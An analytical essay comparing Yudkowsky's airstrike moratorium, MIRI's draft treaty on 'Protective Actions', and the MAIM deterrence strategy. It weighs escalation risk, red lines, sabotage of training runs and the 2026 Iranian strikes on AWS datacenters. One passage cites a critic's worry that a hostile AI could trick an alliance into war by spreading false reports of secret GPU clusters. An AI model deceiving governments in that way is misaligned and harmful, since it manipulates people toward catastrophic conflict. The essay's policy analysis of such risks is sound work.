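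Article XII of the agreement covers the use of force, which it calls "Protective Actions." These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips, and military action to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, countries must first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but non-members have made no such promise, so attacking one still carries the risk of retaliation that Yudkowsky accepted in 2023.

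These steps give MIRI's proposal something like the escalation ladder that Yudkowsky's essay lacked. The two sides have also moved closer on authority. Under MIRI's proposal, any member with credible evidence may attack without asking permission. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, reviews the attack afterward. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council acts by unanimous consensus, so either country could presumably block a ruling against itself. In MIRI's *Article XII*, the version published with the book, the council also had to report to a conference of all the members, but Scher and colleagues dropped that requirement. A great power would judge for itself whether to attack, much as it would under MAIM, although it would have to give its reasons.

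The trigger has changed too. Under Article XII, members need credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, so building a cluster is not enough by itself. MIRI's *Article I*, also from the book's draft, denies countries outside the treaty the chips for such a cluster, and *Article II* presumes that unauthorized AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. But if the invented country's cluster only runs existing commercial chatbots, it isn't developing anything, so the members would probably begin with sanctions and demands for inspection.

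Scher and colleagues are stricter about countries that leave. A departing member must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and it can still be attacked if it later pursues superintelligence. They cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested nuclear weapons despite sanctions. To make leaving harder, they suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches as a way to make MAIM more stable.

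Scher and colleagues also use the language of deterrence, explaining that they wrote openly about attacks because "this deterrence regime is core to the effectiveness of the agreement." But their deterrence has a different purpose from MAIM's. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) contrasts the agreement with the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, and stresses that the agreement would also stop superpowers and companies from developing it.

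The two sides hope for somewhat similar endings. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the halt after researchers had spent years solving the problem of making AI safe, and they suggest a cautious project under global monitoring might then go ahead. That resembles the slow, jointly supervised development that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But Scher and colleagues would first stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, while Hendrycks and colleagues would let AI development continue during a standoff they do not want to last that long.

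## Whether an objection to one proposal also applies to the other

The comparison invites two arguments that pull in opposite directions. An opponent of MAIM could use it to show that the 2025 paper is reckless:

1. Yudkowsky's essay was reckless, because bombing a nuclear power's datacenter could start a nuclear war.
2. MAIM's escalation ladder includes bombing a nuclear power's datacenter.
3. Therefore MAIM is reckless.

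A supporter of Yudkowsky could use it to show that he was right:

1. MAIM is respectable strategy.
2. MAIM includes the act that Yudkowsky named.
3. Therefore the essay is vindicated.

Both proposals share the same middle step, and it is true. Anyone who thinks the essay was reckless but MAIM is respectable therefore has to find some other difference between them.

Both proposals include airstrikes on datacenters, but this alone doesn't show that if one is reckless, the other is too. A risk is reckless when the person taking it lacks a good enough reason, so the argument depends on the reasons behind the two proposals being equally poor. It also depends on MAIM's use of airstrikes as a late resort being about as dangerous as Yudkowsky's use of them as the standard penalty.

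The vindication argument has a larger gap, because "respectable" is ambiguous. If it means that prominent people will publicly endorse an idea, the 2025 paper shows that it wasn't unthinkable for Yudkowsky to mention airstrikes. That doesn't support his moratorium, which the paper rejects. If it means that the idea is sound, the premise is disputed. Eight days after the paper's release, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, a research organization that has advised the American government on nuclear strategy since the early Cold War.

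### Whether a strike would lead to war

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who doubted that a nuclear power would give in to Yudkowsky's ultimatum used a hypothetical example. In it, Xi Jinping announces that AI threatens humanity's survival and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombs datacenters in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%, because the US government would suspect a bluff, and if it gave in, China and other countries could keep making such demands. It would more likely hide its datacenters and speed up AI research, hoping to find a defense against nuclear weapons. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

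The critic recognized that Yudkowsky had proposed an alliance acting under a treaty, but thought that a nuclear power that refused to sign would face much the same ultimatum. That seems right. But in the example, one state threatens another without any treaty, which is closer to MAIM than to Yudkowsky's plan. Hendrycks and Schmidt described nearly the same scenario in TIME, with the two countries reversed. The objection therefore also applies to MAIM.

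Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection, because under MAIM the threatened country can keep its AI industry if it gives up its bid for dominance. The early steps of the escalation ladder are also secret, so a government can slow down without surrendering publicly. Delaney suggests that the United States could attribute a slowdown to its own worries about safety. He estimates a 60% chance that it would back down, far above the critic's 1%, but he assumes that China has already done serious damage, which would show that it wasn't bluffing. He also thinks American voters would care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world.

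The milder steps might fail, though. thezvi thought that launching missiles at many datacenters would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps even nuclear war, and doubted that any attack could both work reliably and stay confined to AI. But thezvi also wrote that a successful strike doesn't automatically lead to escalation, so the objection is about how likely escalation is.

One response is to build datacenters far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend and as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would save lives if an attack came. Companies already plan to put 67% of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. But distance from cities may not calm the victim much. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim could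 see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended.

Yudkowsky's alliance could adopt both remedies too, by starting with sabotage and asking for remote datacenters. MIRI's later draft agreement already requires milder measures first in most cases. MAIM's escalation ladder makes it less reckless than his original essay, because fewer disputes would end in bombing. Once a government reaches the fourth step and bombs a datacenter, the danger of nuclear war is much the same under either proposal.

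Whether that danger is justified depends on what the attack would prevent. Delaney reasons that avoiding escalation should come first if a nuclear war would be bad enough, but that forcing a slowdown could be worth some airstrikes if researchers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without a long pause. Yudkowsky's argument rests on the second condition. A government that fears only foreign domination has a weaker justification for risking nuclear war, because most people would survive being dominated. MAIM can therefore be harder to defend on this point than Yudkowsky's essay.

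Past attacks on weapons programs help little in estimating the risk. Yudkowsky's precedent was Israel's strike on Iraq, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it never did, even though China had not yet tested a bomb.

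### Iran's attacks on datacenters in the Gulf

Iran has now bombed large datacenters, though not to stop an AI project. After the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, Iran retaliated against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran’s revenge*, for the Associated Press, that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were hit directly and a drone landed near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises datacenter operators, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

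The attacks support a premise of both proposals, that datacenters are easy to damage. An IT professor told Chan that such massive buildings are hard to hide, and their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders. Iran needed only drones, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had based their argument on hypersonic missiles.

The damage also lasted. In September, Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reported that Amazon could not recover data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) attributes the losses to the March drone strikes. Some of the damage in Bahrain may be more recent, because Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed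 Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

It is harder to draw lessons about stopping a training run. Amazon designs its cloud services so that other datacenters can take over when one fails, and the first disruption stayed local. A training run that depends on one giant cluster would be easier to interrupt. But a country with several such clusters and saved copies of its work could start again.

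The attacks can't show how a nuclear power would react to bombing on its own soil, because neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and Iran and the United States were already at war. Two researchers at the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect that American and Chinese datacenters will mostly be inside those countries' borders, which should protect them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." A strike under either MAIM or Yudkowsky's moratorium would be one of those most aggressive attacks.

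Iran also kept adding targets. About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle datacenter in Dubai, and Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. This slightly supports thezvi's doubt that strikes would stay limited, but a country already at war has less reason to hold back.

### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

Critics of MAIM have objected most strongly to its trigger, because a state has to find its rival's GPU clusters and also work out what the rival is using them for.

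MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, opens with Yudkowsky's sentence about destroying a rogue datacenter and then explains why MAIM would probably not work. Abecassis later helped write MIRI's draft agreement. His main objection concerns red lines, the thresholds that would trigger a response. AI developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding flaws in software. Improving a model's general programming ability also brings it closer to doing AI research, even if no one intended it, and developers can add to its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to track all this through spies.

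On the social network X, Hendrycks suggested that one red line could be thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected this to take months to produce superintelligence, and thought rivals could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replied that a state that waited for this would be acting at the last possible moment, and that it might not have months to act.

In their answer to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that most projections do allow months or years. Like Delaney, they also argued that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This is a good answer to the complaint that red lines must be exact, but a rival might not notice automated AI research at all, whereas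 a nationwide blackout is obvious.

Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they would let states agree on earlier and clearer limits. Abecassis considered this part of the plan circular, because states are to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, also discusses the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but that doesn't make MAIM easier to operate.

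A limit on computing power is easier to check. Hendrycks and colleagues write, when discussing chip smuggling, that satellites can easily find undeclared datacenters. Abecassis would set the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Checking would become harder if governments kept lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky wanted, because small clusters are easier to hide.

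False evidence could mislead either scheme. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that a hostile AI could trick an alliance into a war by spreading false reports of secret GPU clusters, like the reports of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. MAIM is more exposed to this danger because inspectors who visit an empty warehouse can see that it contains no GPUs, but they would have more trouble disproving a rumor about what a real datacenter is for. The difficulty of detection is therefore a stronger objection to MAIM than to Yudkowsky's proposal, even though Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it.

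### Whether the threat would be believed

Even a state that could recognize a dangerous project might not act. thezvi argued that MAIM works only if everyone is confident that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, will attack to stop it, and will either succeed or start a total war. Governments have often failed to act in such situations, as when North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. thezvi sees a central danger that a rival will mean its threat but the builder won't believe it.

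In the MIRI essay, Abecassis doubted that sabotage could do enough damage to deter anyone. He distinguished deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival regret the project even if it succeeds. MAIM is mainly meant as denial. But developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice sabotage and return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he described, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He acknowledged that the sample was small. If sabotage only causes delay, a state would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is more likely to start a wider war.

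Rehman and colleagues added that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival has wrecked, so it may as well keep going. Mazarr later restated the RAND case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing more bluntly that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thought that a state that got superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

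Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They don't expect any state to go that far. If one did, MAIM would have slowed the race without deterring that state.

These objections are somewhat weaker against Yudkowsky's moratorium. Its members would have shut down their own clusters, which would show that they took the danger seriously. A country that gave up its cluster would not fall behind them, so it would lose less by stopping than it would under MAIM. The members might also have only a few clusters to destroy, but if the United States or China refused to join, Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets would apply in full.

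Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that governments have already accepted that superintelligence could kill everyone. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a world this worried would have better options than war, such as spending billions or even trillions on making AI safe, imposing sanctions on a holdout, or cutting off its supply of chips. This objection is weaker against MAIM, which is supposed to operate between rivals who have not agreed on anything.

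Abecassis ended by asking why governments don't already threaten or sabotage one another's AI projects, beyond restricting chip exports. This question is also harder for MAIM than for Yudkowsky's proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues need an answer because they say that MAIM is already the default, whereas Yudkowsky never claimed that governments shared his view.

Abecassis did credit the paper with recognizing that states won't stand by while others develop AI without restriction. But he wanted threats that would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, which is Yudkowsky's aim. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* carries a notice that it gives its author's opinions and does not speak for the whole institute. Still, someone at Yudkowsky's own institute compared the two proposals and found MAIM inadequate, which counts against the idea that MAIM is simply Yudkowsky's plan in more respectable form.

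### Whether a treaty would make the threat legitimate

Rehman and colleagues also objected to the threat itself, calling it "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that the threat is self-defense. In their view, the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and a rival that threatens to sabotage its project is trying to preserve some balance of power. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

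This reply shows that coercion can be justified, but MAIM may still be coercive. It also assumes that the project is a bid for dominance, when the rival may be judging a company that says it is building a commercial product. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, self-defense fits his case better, because an AI that kills everyone threatens every country. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that even a state's allies would have reason to fear its losing control.

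A treaty would partly answer the objection that an attack is unilateral, since a member that broke its own promise would have less cause to complain. It is a weaker answer when the target never signed. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a local disease, and foreign governments bombing Uganda under a treaty it had not joined. The attack would be less unilateral if more countries had signed, unless one member acted alone, as MIRI's draft allows, but it would still coerce Uganda just as much.

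A commenter on the forum defended Yudkowsky by saying he had only described how governments enforce treaties, sometimes or perhaps always by force. Another replied that most treaties rely on other means, such as economic sanctions or the threat that the other parties will stop complying too. The second commenter describes most treaties more accurately, but Yudkowsky could answer that those penalties come too late if one violation kills everyone.

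The RAND critics' later proposals suggest that a moratorium would not have satisfied them. Mazarr, one of the critics, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no country would gain complete dominance at a single moment. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and another of the critics, Mueller, likewise want to make the AI industry more resilient and avoid disrupting American progress.

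Hiding and hardening datacenters would make MAIM harder to maintain, because MAIM depends on keeping datacenters exposed. It would also make a moratorium harder to enforce. The agreement Mazarr has in mind would forbid the attacks that Yudkowsky's agreement would authorize.
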